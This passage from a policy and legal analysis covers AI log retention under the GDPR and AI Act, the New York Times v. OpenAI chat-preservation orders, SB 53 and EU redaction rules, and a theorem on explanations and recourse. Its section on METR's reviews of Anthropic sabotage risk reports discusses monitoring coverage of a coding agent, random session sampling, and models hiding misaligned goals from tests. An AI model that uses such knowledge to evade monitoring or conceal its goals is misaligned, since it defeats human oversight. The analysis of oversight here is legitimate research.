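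Lawyers could break this circle in two ways. They could read "provided otherwise" narrowly, to cover only a specific rule that sets a different retention period, such as a national law on personnel records. The six-month minimum would then nearly always apply. Or they could read it broadly, to include the general principles of minimisation and storage limitation. The employer would then have to justify each item in the log and might have to delete some early. The wording gives some support to the broad reading, because the GDPR contains hardly any fixed periods, so a narrow reading would leave the reference to data protection law with little effect. But the broad reading would weaken the six-month minimum by letting general principles override it.

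The clause establishes which law has priority, but not how long companies should keep records. The company decides that first, then a data protection authority if someone complains, and finally the courts. This is a weakness because a company whose system has made embarrassing mistakes has an incentive to cite privacy as a reason for deleting the evidence. In many cases the company can avoid the conflict by keeping the record of events for six months and removing identifying details sooner. The remaining record can still show a pattern of errors, but it won't help an applicant who wants to know about one particular decision.

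### The data-retention rulings

EU law has set a six-month minimum for keeping records before. A 2006 directive made telephone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications, such as the numbers they dialled and their internet addresses, but not the content. According to *EU Data Retention Directive*, a report from the US Library of Congress, they had to keep these for between six months and two years so that the authorities could use them against serious crime. The EU's top court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, annulled the directive on 8 April 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*.

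The court applied the proportionality test, which EU law uses for any measure that limits a fundamental right. According to LexBlog's *CJEU annuls Data Retention Directive* (2014), the judges first found that retention was an appropriate means of fighting crime, then found that the directive went beyond what was strictly necessary.

A little notation connects this test with the trade-off frontier. Let $b(m)$ be how well a measure $m$ serves its aim and $c(m)$ how far it intrudes on privacy. The measure is appropriate if $b(m) > 0$. In its textbook form, the necessity test fails $m$ if there is an alternative $m'$ with

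$$b(m') \ge b(m) \quad \text{and} \quad c(m') < c(m).$$

Such a measure is off the frontier. Many lawyers add a final stage, in which they ask whether the benefit justifies the remaining intrusion. Developers can use the same steps in a safety case. The court in 2014 was stricter than the textbook formula, because it held the broad directive to be unnecessary even though a narrower one would probably have caught fewer criminals.

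The judges objected that the directive covered practically everyone in the EU, including people with no link to crime. According to *Chapter 5*, a summary of the legal constraints on surveillance, they also found that it did not require a court or independent body to approve access, set the same six-month minimum for all data, and protected the records too weakly against abuse. Most of these defects concern whose data is kept and who can access it, rather than how long it is kept.

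Later rulings refined the test. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) the court applied it to national laws and rejected general and indiscriminate retention as a means of fighting crime, but accepted retention targeted at particular people or places for serious crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) it allowed governments to order general retention for a limited time when national security faces a serious threat that is present or foreseeable. In *SpaceNet* (2022) it rejected a German law with much shorter retention periods, four weeks for location data and ten weeks for most other records, because even a few weeks of such data can reveal a great deal about someone's private life. In a second *La Quadrature du Net* case (2024), which concerned online copyright infringement, it accepted general retention of internet addresses for ordinary offences if companies store them strictly apart from other data,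 so that nobody can use them to build a detailed picture of a person's life.

It is unclear how far these rulings apply to AI logs. The AI Act's logging duty is easier to defend than the directive was, because it covers only high-risk systems, lets the company choose which events to record, and is meant to find faults in the product rather than to watch the public. But the directive excluded the content of communications, while a carelessly designed AI log may include the full text of what people wrote. The Act also lets authorities obtain a provider's logs on a reasoned request and does not mention prior court approval. The rulings probably pose little risk to an employer that logs scores and model versions, but an employer that stores every applicant's correspondence and cites the AI Act as the reason should expect legal trouble.

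### The order to stop deleting chats

The American case began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. Other publishers brought similar suits. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces these articles for users, so the chats are evidence. Under US law, a party to a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, even if it would normally delete it.

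In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all its chat logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, whether a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* notes that the order included temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

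The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked the court to reconsider. It wrote that the order would force it to disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that the deleted chats were irrelevant, since it was already keeping tens of billions of others. Preserving them, it said, was disproportionate to the needs of the case.

Wang rejected the request on 16 May. OpenAI's argument assumed that deleted chats resemble the ones it keeps, but Wang had suggested in January that they might not, because someone who uses ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. Wang made no finding on proportionality and invited both sides to propose limits or a way to check whether deleted chats differ from the rest. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang said that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not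 become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright.

This reasoning is a defensible basis for a temporary order, because a court can lift the order later but cannot bring back a deleted chat. It is a weaker justification for preserving everything for more than four months, because nobody had shown publicly how often infringers delete their chats, and people also delete chats about their health or their marriage.

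For European users, the two duties came close to a real conflict. Suppose a user in France deleted a chat in June 2025. The order required OpenAI to keep it, but Article 17 of the GDPR gave the user a right to have it erased. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU law or the law of a member state, so an American court order does not qualify. Another exception covers data needed to bring or defend legal claims, but it is doubtful that this extends to every European user's chats, since hardly any of them bear on the lawsuit. The GDPR would no longer have applied to the chats if OpenAI could have made them truly anonymous, but free text is hard to anonymise reliably.

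The parties ended the conflict by agreeing to change the order. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved on 9 October, ended the general preservation duty as of 26 September, after 136 days. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, most of them apparently news sites, wherever the users were.

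In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) conclude that courts will not accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for deleting potential evidence. They advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. This seems like good advice, although it rests on one court's orders. A company able to preserve a narrow group of chats in January might have avoided the blanket order in May.

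### The order to hand over 20 million chats

Besides having OpenAI preserve chats, the publishers wanted to read some of them. They first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted a sample of 20 million from the logs that OpenAI already kept. OpenAI objected to handing over the whole sample, but on 7 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to do so after removing identifying details. She held that OpenAI had not explained why this removal, combined with the existing protective order restricting how the lawyers may use evidence, would not protect its users enough.

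OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe copyright. If so, the publishers would receive 20 million private conversations to find fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. OpenAI proposed to search for chats that mentioned the publishers' work and produce only those. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein rejected this proposal on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that this was partly because chats without any copied text can still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. For example, showing that copying is rare requires counting the chats that contain none.

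Stein also found that OpenAI had cited no case that requires a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible. An American judge asks whether the burden of producing evidence is reasonable given the needs of the case, and may approve a measure even if a less intrusive one exists. This is the main difference from the EU's necessity test, which a measure fails if a less intrusive one would work as well. The EU judges were also reviewing a law that applied across the EU, while Stein was reviewing a ruling on evidence in one lawsuit. Stein gave less weight to privacy than the EU court did, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of its business.

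In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). One safeguard that had justified the January ruling was the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million. The March order raised the total to more than five times that number.

In July the publishers, filing jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI. They say it kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and repeatedly claimed it could not search its logs when it could. They also say that by June 2023 it had already collected 78 million chats and removed the identifying details. If they are right, some of OpenAI's objections about cost and difficulty were unfounded, though this would not settle its privacy argument. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite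 history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies obstructing the case and accuses the publishers of trying to "rewrite history". *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the main copyright questions were still awaiting a ruling in early November.

### What technical measures can do

Both cases involve the same tools for reducing the conflict: removing identities, storing data separately, deleting it after a short fixed period, and keeping only a sample.

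Pseudonymisation replaces names and other identifiers with codes and stores the key that links them separately. It suits the employer's log, where the identifying part is a single application number. The log still counts as personal data under the GDPR as long as someone could link the code to a person, so the employer's duties continue. But someone who steals only the log learns little.

Chats are much harder to anonymise, because people identify themselves in what they write. A user might mention an employer, a rare illness and a small town in one conversation. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical blog post, argues that researchers have repeatedly traced supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. The protective order reduces this risk by limiting how the lawyers may use the chats, but it does not make the chats anonymous.

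Removing more text makes the chats less useful as evidence. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI first delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, an average of roughly 950 for each of the 20 million chats. Wang called the data "unusable". Five weeks later OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions, but the publishers complain that it still hid some of their names and web domains, which they needed for their searches. There may be no level of redaction for free text that protects everyone and leaves the evidence intact.

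Separate storage limits who can see the data and what they can combine it with. In 2024 the EU court accepted general retention of IP addresses on condition that they were kept strictly separate from other data. An employer could have one team hold the AI log and another hold the key to the applicants' names, and combine the two only after a complaint. In the ChatGPT case, separate storage kept deleted chats out of OpenAI's ordinary systems. But a user who presses "delete" expects the chat to disappear, and a chat stored separately can still be stolen or used as evidence in another lawsuit.

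Short fixed retention periods limit how much data a thief or a court can reach at any one time. *SpaceNet* shows that they do not make a retention measure lawful if it covers everyone without distinction. They can also leave no logs to examine when someone finds a fault late, as in the example of the hospital that deletes its logs after 60 days. In a lawsuit, a company can follow a fixed deletion schedule only until the duty to preserve begins. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), argues that a company that cared about privacy would not collect all this data in the first place. Collecting no data would protect users, since a court cannot preserve a chat that nobody recorded, but the AI Act will rule this out for high-risk systems in the EU.

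Sampling works well for some purposes and not at all for others. To estimate what share $p$ of chats has some feature, to within a margin $e$, a standard formula (Cochran's) gives the sample size

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If half of all chats had the feature, about 9,600 would be enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point. Rare features need far more. If one chat in 10,000 reproduces an article, a sample of 9,600 would contain about one such chat. A sample of 20 million would contain about 2,000, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4% of its value. With the 120 million chats that the publishers first wanted, the margin would shrink to about 2%, at the price of exposing six times as many conversations. For estimating a rate, then, the smaller sample was a sensible compromise.

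No sample of the surviving chats can correct for the deleted ones, however. Suppose users deleted 10% of all chats, and the deleted chats were five times as likely to reproduce an article. The true rate would be

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$$

per 10,000, or 40% higher than the surviving chats suggest, and a larger sample of survivors would give the same wrong answer more precisely. This was Wang's worry. In June 2025 a proposed order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* (2025) would have dealt with it by comparing a test sample with a control sample and lifting the preservation order if they did not differ. The News Plaintiffs write that the court did order a sampling exercise, but the public version of their filing has the results blacked out.

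The same comparison suggests a less intrusive order than the one of 13 May. OpenAI could have kept a random one in every thousand of the chats it was about to delete. From a billion chats, this would give a sample of a million. About 500 of them would reproduce an article at the higher rate in the example, and about 100 at the lower rate, so the court could easily have told the two rates apart while OpenAI still carried out 99.9% of the deletions. The publishers would have lost the chance to find particular deleted chats, which might have been their most striking examples. Losing individual records would matter more under the AI Act. A 5% sample of an employer's logs would help the provider monitor its product, but 19 out of 20 applicants who complained would have no record of their case.

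## Publishing safeguards and protecting them: redaction rules in California and the EU

OpenAI redacted its users' chats before handing them to the publishers' lawyers. AI developers also redact documents about their own safety measures before publishing them. The public and regulators need the details in these documents to check for themselves which safeguards a developer has and whether they work, but the same details might help someone misuse or steal a model.

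California and the EU both require developers of the most capable models to disclose some information about their safeguards, and both let developers withhold some details. They differ mainly in who can read the full text.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The legislature found that developers' voluntary reporting had been inconsistent, and it wanted more accountability and public trust.

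These companies must publish a framework that describes how they approach ten matters, including how they decide that a model could be dangerous, what they do about it, how they use outside assessors, and how they protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

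A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

Under this clause, a developer can satisfy both the duty to publish and the need for security by publishing a document with parts removed. The dispute is over what is "necessary", which the developer judges first.

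The redaction clause is hard to enforce. A developer has to explain a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it can withhold the explanation too if explaining would reveal the secret. The clause also does not specify who may read the unredacted text during the five years. The Attorney General could presumably obtain it in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

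A larger gap is that the clause covers only what a developer writes and then removes, so a company that describes its defences against theft in two vague sentences has nothing to redact. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law. The Act offers some protection against vagueness by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer can therefore say nothing about a safeguard, but it can't describe one in a way that hides a serious known failure.

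California officials receive little information about safeguards that the public does not. Large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, and they report serious incidents to it, but they do not have to send it an unredacted copy of their framework.

### The European and New York rules

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework, each update to it (Zhu, *Silent Revision*, 2026), and a report on each model. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code's safety chapter, they publish only summaries of these documents, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may leave out anything that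 would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, makes the same distinction between what the AI Office receives and what the public sees.

EU officials can therefore routinely compare the public version with the full text, unlike officials in California. But the public is entitled to more in California, where it gets the document itself with redactions marked. The Code entitles Europeans only to a summary, which can omit a subject without showing that anything is missing. In practice, Europeans can also read what developers publish for California. Anthropic, for example, uses one published framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements.

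New York first chose an approach closer to the EU's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the RAISE Act as first signed would have required developers to give their unredacted safety protocols to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. It would also have required an annual independent audit. The legislature then repealed this text and replaced it with one modelled on California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes nearly the same redaction rule as SB 53's, with the same five-year retention period. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York may still add requirements, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a section on rulemaking.

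### What developers have withheld so far

Nobody appears to have counted redactions across developers or publicly challenged one under SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported the best-known complaint under the Act in February, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not following its own framework when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group could compare OpenAI's conduct with its commitments because those commitments were public, which outsiders cannot do when a company has redacted them.

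There is better evidence on another kind of withholding, in which developers revise their safety frameworks without fully disclosing what changed. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, and checked whether each developer's own account of a revision described the changes. These accounts did not fully describe 64% of material changes, and for 30% they did not mention even the general class of commitment. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers failed to identify weakenings more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%).

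These figures depend on judgements about what counts as material. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu was the only person to check it. Even so, security is a poor explanation for most of these omissions, because when both versions are public, a determined attacker can compare them and find any change the account leaves out. The omissions mostly keep changes from busy readers, and carelessness may be a good explanation for them.

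Anthropic had predicted that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. The Act requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but not a list of what changed. Anthropic's own compliance framework includes such a list, covering four versions. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list against them.

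### Testing the security argument

The argument that disclosure harms security depends on four premises:

- Attackers would not learn the detail anyway.
- The detail would make an attack easier or more likely to succeed.
- The developer could not repair the weakness before attackers used it.
- The harm would outweigh what the public and other defenders gain.

Cryptographers have long distrusted security that depends on hiding a design. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak, and replacing a design is much harder than replacing a key. This principle suits the encryption of model weights, but it suits a misuse classifier less well because a classifier has no short key to replace. Much of what the classifier has learned has to stay secret, and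 changing that means retraining it. Designers can also follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing anything, since it only requires them to assume that the enemy knows the design.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire proposed a more general test, which compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Secrecy works best against a first attack. It loses value if attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, but regains some if the defender can keep changing the defence.

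A simple calculation shows how much the number of attempts matters. Suppose each attempt reveals a hidden detail with probability $q$, and attackers share what they find. The chance that the detail is still secret after $n$ attempts is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 0.1%, the secret has a 98% chance of surviving 20 attempts but only about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot's filter, so the filter's visible behaviour is closer to the 10,000-attempt case. The network that stores the model weights is closer to the 20-attempt case, because break-in attempts are rarer and more likely to have consequences for the attacker. The premise that attackers would not learn the detail anyway is therefore weak for much of a filter's behaviour but fairly strong for the protection of weights.

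AI flaws may be harder to repair than those in ordinary software. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether publishing AI research helps or hinders misuse. Disclosing a software flaw often helps on balance, because the maker can write a patch and send it to users. They argued that AI researchers should not simply adopt the software norm of disclosure, since some harmful uses of AI exploit weaknesses in people and institutions, which are harder to fix.

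Their argument has mixed results when applied to safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can update a filter for everyone at once, which is faster than waiting for millions of users to install a patch. But correcting one failure of a neural network often leaves similar failures in place. And if people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot repair their copies.

The benefits of disclosure are less vivid than an attack, so it is easy to accept the last premise too quickly. Outside researchers find faults that developers miss. Some privately trained networks looked robust until Boenisch and colleagues tried a different attack, which was possible because they could reproduce the training method. Disclosure also lets voters, customers and legislators judge a company, which has value even when it doesn't improve any safeguard.

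### Four levels of detail

The premises hold to different degrees depending on whether a developer discloses that a safeguard exists, how well it performs, how it works, or where it fails.

Disclosing that a safeguard exists weakens security very little, since anyone who runs into a filter knows that there is one. Developers already disclose many of their safeguards in this way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that all twelve published policies included measures against misuse of deployed models, and eleven included measures to protect weights. Outsiders can hold companies to these statements. There are a few exceptions, such as hidden alarms that catch intruders, but even then a company can usually disclose that it has alarms without disclosing where they are.

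The public would learn much more from performance figures, and the case for publishing them is strong. In its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, a coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. Readers learn from this that most activity went unmonitored. If Anthropic picks the 10% at random, a wrongdoer can learn little from the figure about which sessions are unmonitored. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the rate is part of the design, so it can be public as long as the random selection, which serves as the key, stays secret.

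Overall detection and false-alarm rates should normally be public. A detailed breakdown by topic or type of attack would show attackers where to concentrate, so it can go to a regulator instead. SB 53 does not clearly require either disclosure. A developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, but it can probably do this without stating how often a filter fails.

Information about how a safeguard works should be only partly public. A developer can disclose that a second model checks each answer and that people review serious alerts, which lets experts notice any obvious hole in the design. It is reasonable to redact exact thresholds and training examples, because they add little to public understanding and could help someone evade the filter.

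A safeguard's known failures are the most dangerous details to publish, and developers have the strongest motive to hide them. If the developer can fix a flaw, the usual practice in software security is a good model. The developer tells those who can repair the flaw, then publishes it after the repair or after a set period. If nobody knows how to fix the flaw, waiting for a repair could keep it secret permanently, so the developer should publish the consequence without the method. For example, it could say that its filter does not reliably stop skilled attackers. If it describes the filter as effective, it risks breaking SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

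### Showing the full text to a trusted reviewer

A developer can also show the unredacted document to an outsider, who keeps the details confidential but publishes a judgement on the redactions. The public then learns whether the redacted text matters without seeing it.

Anthropic did this with its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning the risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. In February 2026 it gave METR the unredacted text, and it later answered more than two dozen questions. METR judged the redactions on four criteria:

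- what kind of information they covered and how much
- whether the stated reasons were right
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
- whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR would also have labelled the public safety redaction as protecting operational security. In METR's view, publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

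The mislabelled passage could matter legally because SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets, and not everything commercially sensitive is a trade secret. The redaction rule applies only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the Act, and it is unclear whether this report is one of them. Anthropic's proposal for a national law, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, would avoid the problem by also allowing companies to redact confidential business information, but that would make it easier to withhold information that is merely awkward for them.

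METR's review also shows that a report can omit important information without redacting anything. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. This and other private information led METR to downgrade a significant concern to a minor one, while the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions overall. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have put the private information in its report.

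METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier, less reassuring case, in which some redactions did bear on the conclusion. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.1 was low, but it relied on redacted information about how much more computation had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared these details with METR, but readers still could not see them. METR considered the redactions appropriate because the details would plausibly have helped competitors.

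When a trade secret supports a safety claim, readers can't check the claim even if the redaction is labelled honestly, so they have to rely on the reviewer. This is a harder problem than companies passing off trade secrets as security. SB 53 accepts trade secrets as a reason for redaction, so a developer gains no legal advantage from a false label, though "public safety" may look better to readers. A statement quoted in a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill gives the protection of intellectual property as the purpose of redacting the protocols.

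### How far readers can rely on the reviewer

METR had some independence in the Opus 4.6 review. It published several significant disagreements, and it rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from tests. But Anthropic could veto the whole review, and it checked the text for sensitive information, which led METR to make one minor point less revealing. Anthropic let METR announce that it was doing the review, which made the veto less of a threat because people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

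METR later ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This time the companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could withdraw without anyone outside knowing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes other compromises. Companies could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

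If a company can silently withdraw from a review, what readers see can be distorted even if every published review is honest. Suppose a reviewer would object to the redactions in three cases out of ten, and the company quietly withdraws from two of those three. Readers would then see one objection in eight reviews, or 12.5% instead of 30%. Requiring the reviewer to announce each review at the start would prevent this. So would a legal duty to undergo review, because companies could no longer choose whether to take part.

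*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic. It accepts that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because published reports create a written record that regulators can use later. This is plausible for the published text, but the record of the redacted parts deters a developer only if it expects someone to read the full version one day, and SB 53 gives it little reason to expect that.

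A regulator could change this by requesting a few unredacted documents at random each year. To show that it had not altered them since publication, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each full document alongside the redacted version. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone edits a single word. It reveals practically nothing about the text, provided the developer adds some random characters before computing it. A regulator that obtained the document four years later could recompute the code and confirm that the document was the original, but not that its contents were true.

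## Useful explanations and stable explanations: a proof that they can exclude each other

Disclosure rules such as SB 53 concern what a developer tells the public about a whole system. When a system refuses someone a loan, they usually want an explanation of that one decision, and the law often entitles them to it. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) note in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that American lenders must give "principal reasons" when they refuse credit, and that the EU's AI Act creates a right to an explanation in high-risk fields. These laws give little detail about what a good explanation contains.

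*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that, for some models, no explanation method of a common type can both help people get a different decision and give similar people similar explanations. It seems reasonable to want both.

### The two requirements

A feature attribution gives each feature of an input a number for its importance to one decision. If the model $f$ uses $d$ features, the explanation for a person with features $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, $\varphi_f(x)$, which one can picture as an arrow starting at $x$. Four popular methods produce attributions: LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. LIME imitates the model near one input. SHAP divides the prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, and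 Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a reference input to $x$.

A counterfactual explanation describes the closest input that would have received the favourable decision. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) reports that this definition is still a popular basis for recourse, a change that a person can make to obtain a different decision. The step from the person's features to the counterfactual is also an arrow, so the theorem covers counterfactuals. It does not cover explanations that language models write.

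Fokkema and colleagues call an attribution method recourse sensitive if its arrows point towards changes that work. Suppose a person can change their features by a distance of at most $\delta$, and let $T(x)$ be the set of points within their reach that would satisfy them. Whenever $T(x)$ has any members, the explanation must have the form

$$\varphi_f(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and } y \in T(x).$$

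This standard is easy to meet. The arrow can have any length and point in any direction that works, and if the person has no recourse, the explanation can be anything.

An explanation is robust here if $\varphi_f$ is continuous, so it never jumps when $x$ changes slightly. This requirement is also weak, because it doesn't limit how quickly the explanation may change. Since both requirements are weak, a proof that they conflict also shows that stricter versions of them conflict.

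### A worked example

Van Erven once tried to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card and could not work out why the system kept rejecting it. The experience inspired the paper's running example, a website that accepts a portrait only if the person stands out from the background.

Let the score $x$ be the person's brightness minus the background's, scaled so that the website accepts photos with $x \le -1$ or $x \ge 1$. Suppose a user can edit the photo to change $x$ by up to 1.2.

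| Score of the rejected photo | What works | What the explanation must be |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and −0.2 | Only lowering the score | Negative |
| From −0.2 to 0.2 | Raising or lowering it | Positive or negative, but not zero |
| Between 0.2 and 1 | Only raising the score | Positive |

A continuous explanation that is negative at $-0.5$ and positive at $0.5$ must equal zero somewhere in between, and the table allows this only in the middle range. But everyone in the middle range has recourse in both directions, and an explanation of zero doesn't point in either. So no continuous explanation can be useful to everyone.

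A designer has to give up either usefulness or stability. Suppose the model computes $f(x) = x^2 - 1$ from a user's score $x$ and accepts when the result is at least zero. Telling users with scores below zero to lower them, and everyone else to raise them, always works. But users at $-0.001$ and $0.001$ have nearly identical photos and receive opposite instructions. SmoothGrad's explanation is $2x$, which changes smoothly but is zero at $x = 0$, so it gives a user there no direction.

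Fokkema and colleagues saw this failure when they tested the methods on simple portraits. In one rejected picture, darkening the background would have helped, but each method gave every pixel the same value: zero for the gradient methods, a tiny negative value for SHAP, and a large positive value for one version of LIME. Following the LIME values would brighten every pixel equally, which would leave the contrast unchanged.

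The conflict also depends on how far users can move the score. If they could move it by only 0.9, those near zero would have no recourse, and the explanation could pass through zero there without failing anyone. If they could move it by 2 or more, "raise the score" would work for every rejected user. That advice is stable and meets the definition, but a user at $-0.99$ who followed it would change the score by 1.99 when 0.01 would have been enough. In this example, the two requirements conflict when users can move the score by at least 1 but less than 2.

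### The general result

The theorem extends this example to any number of features. It assumes that:

- how satisfied a person is depends only on the model's output before and after the change
- some change in the output would satisfy a person who is not satisfied already
- the possible inputs include a straight line longer than $\delta$, along which people are free to move
- people can change all their features, or at most a fixed number of them, or can move only in certain directions.

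Under these assumptions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. This is stronger than saying that every method fails on some model, which would still allow a developer to choose a different method for each model. The proof constructs a model much like the photo website, whose output along the straight line is unsatisfactory in the middle and satisfactory on either side.

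The theorem does not apply to many models. Fokkema and colleagues show that if people can change their features freely and the set of accepted inputs is convex, the nearest accepted point gives an explanation that is both useful and continuous. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. For example, if a lender approves everyone whose weighted total exceeds a threshold, its set of accepted inputs is convex. The photo website's set is not convex, because the website accepts $-1$ and $1$ but rejects the points between them.

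Fokkema and colleagues expect this conflict in most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks. That seems right, since such models can easily have accepted regions on opposite sides of a rejected one. But they infer this from the kind of function that causes the conflict, and did not count how many real applicants receive unstable or useless explanations because of it.

### When a person can change only one feature

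People find advice easier to follow if it names one thing to change. For advice of this kind, Fokkema and colleagues found exactly which models cause the conflict. Each feature defines two groups, the people who would succeed by raising that feature alone and the people who would succeed by lowering it alone. Many people belong to several groups. A useful and continuous explanation exists if and only if one can assign each person to one of their groups so that the resulting groups never touch. People who are already satisfied form another group, which has to meet a slightly looser condition.

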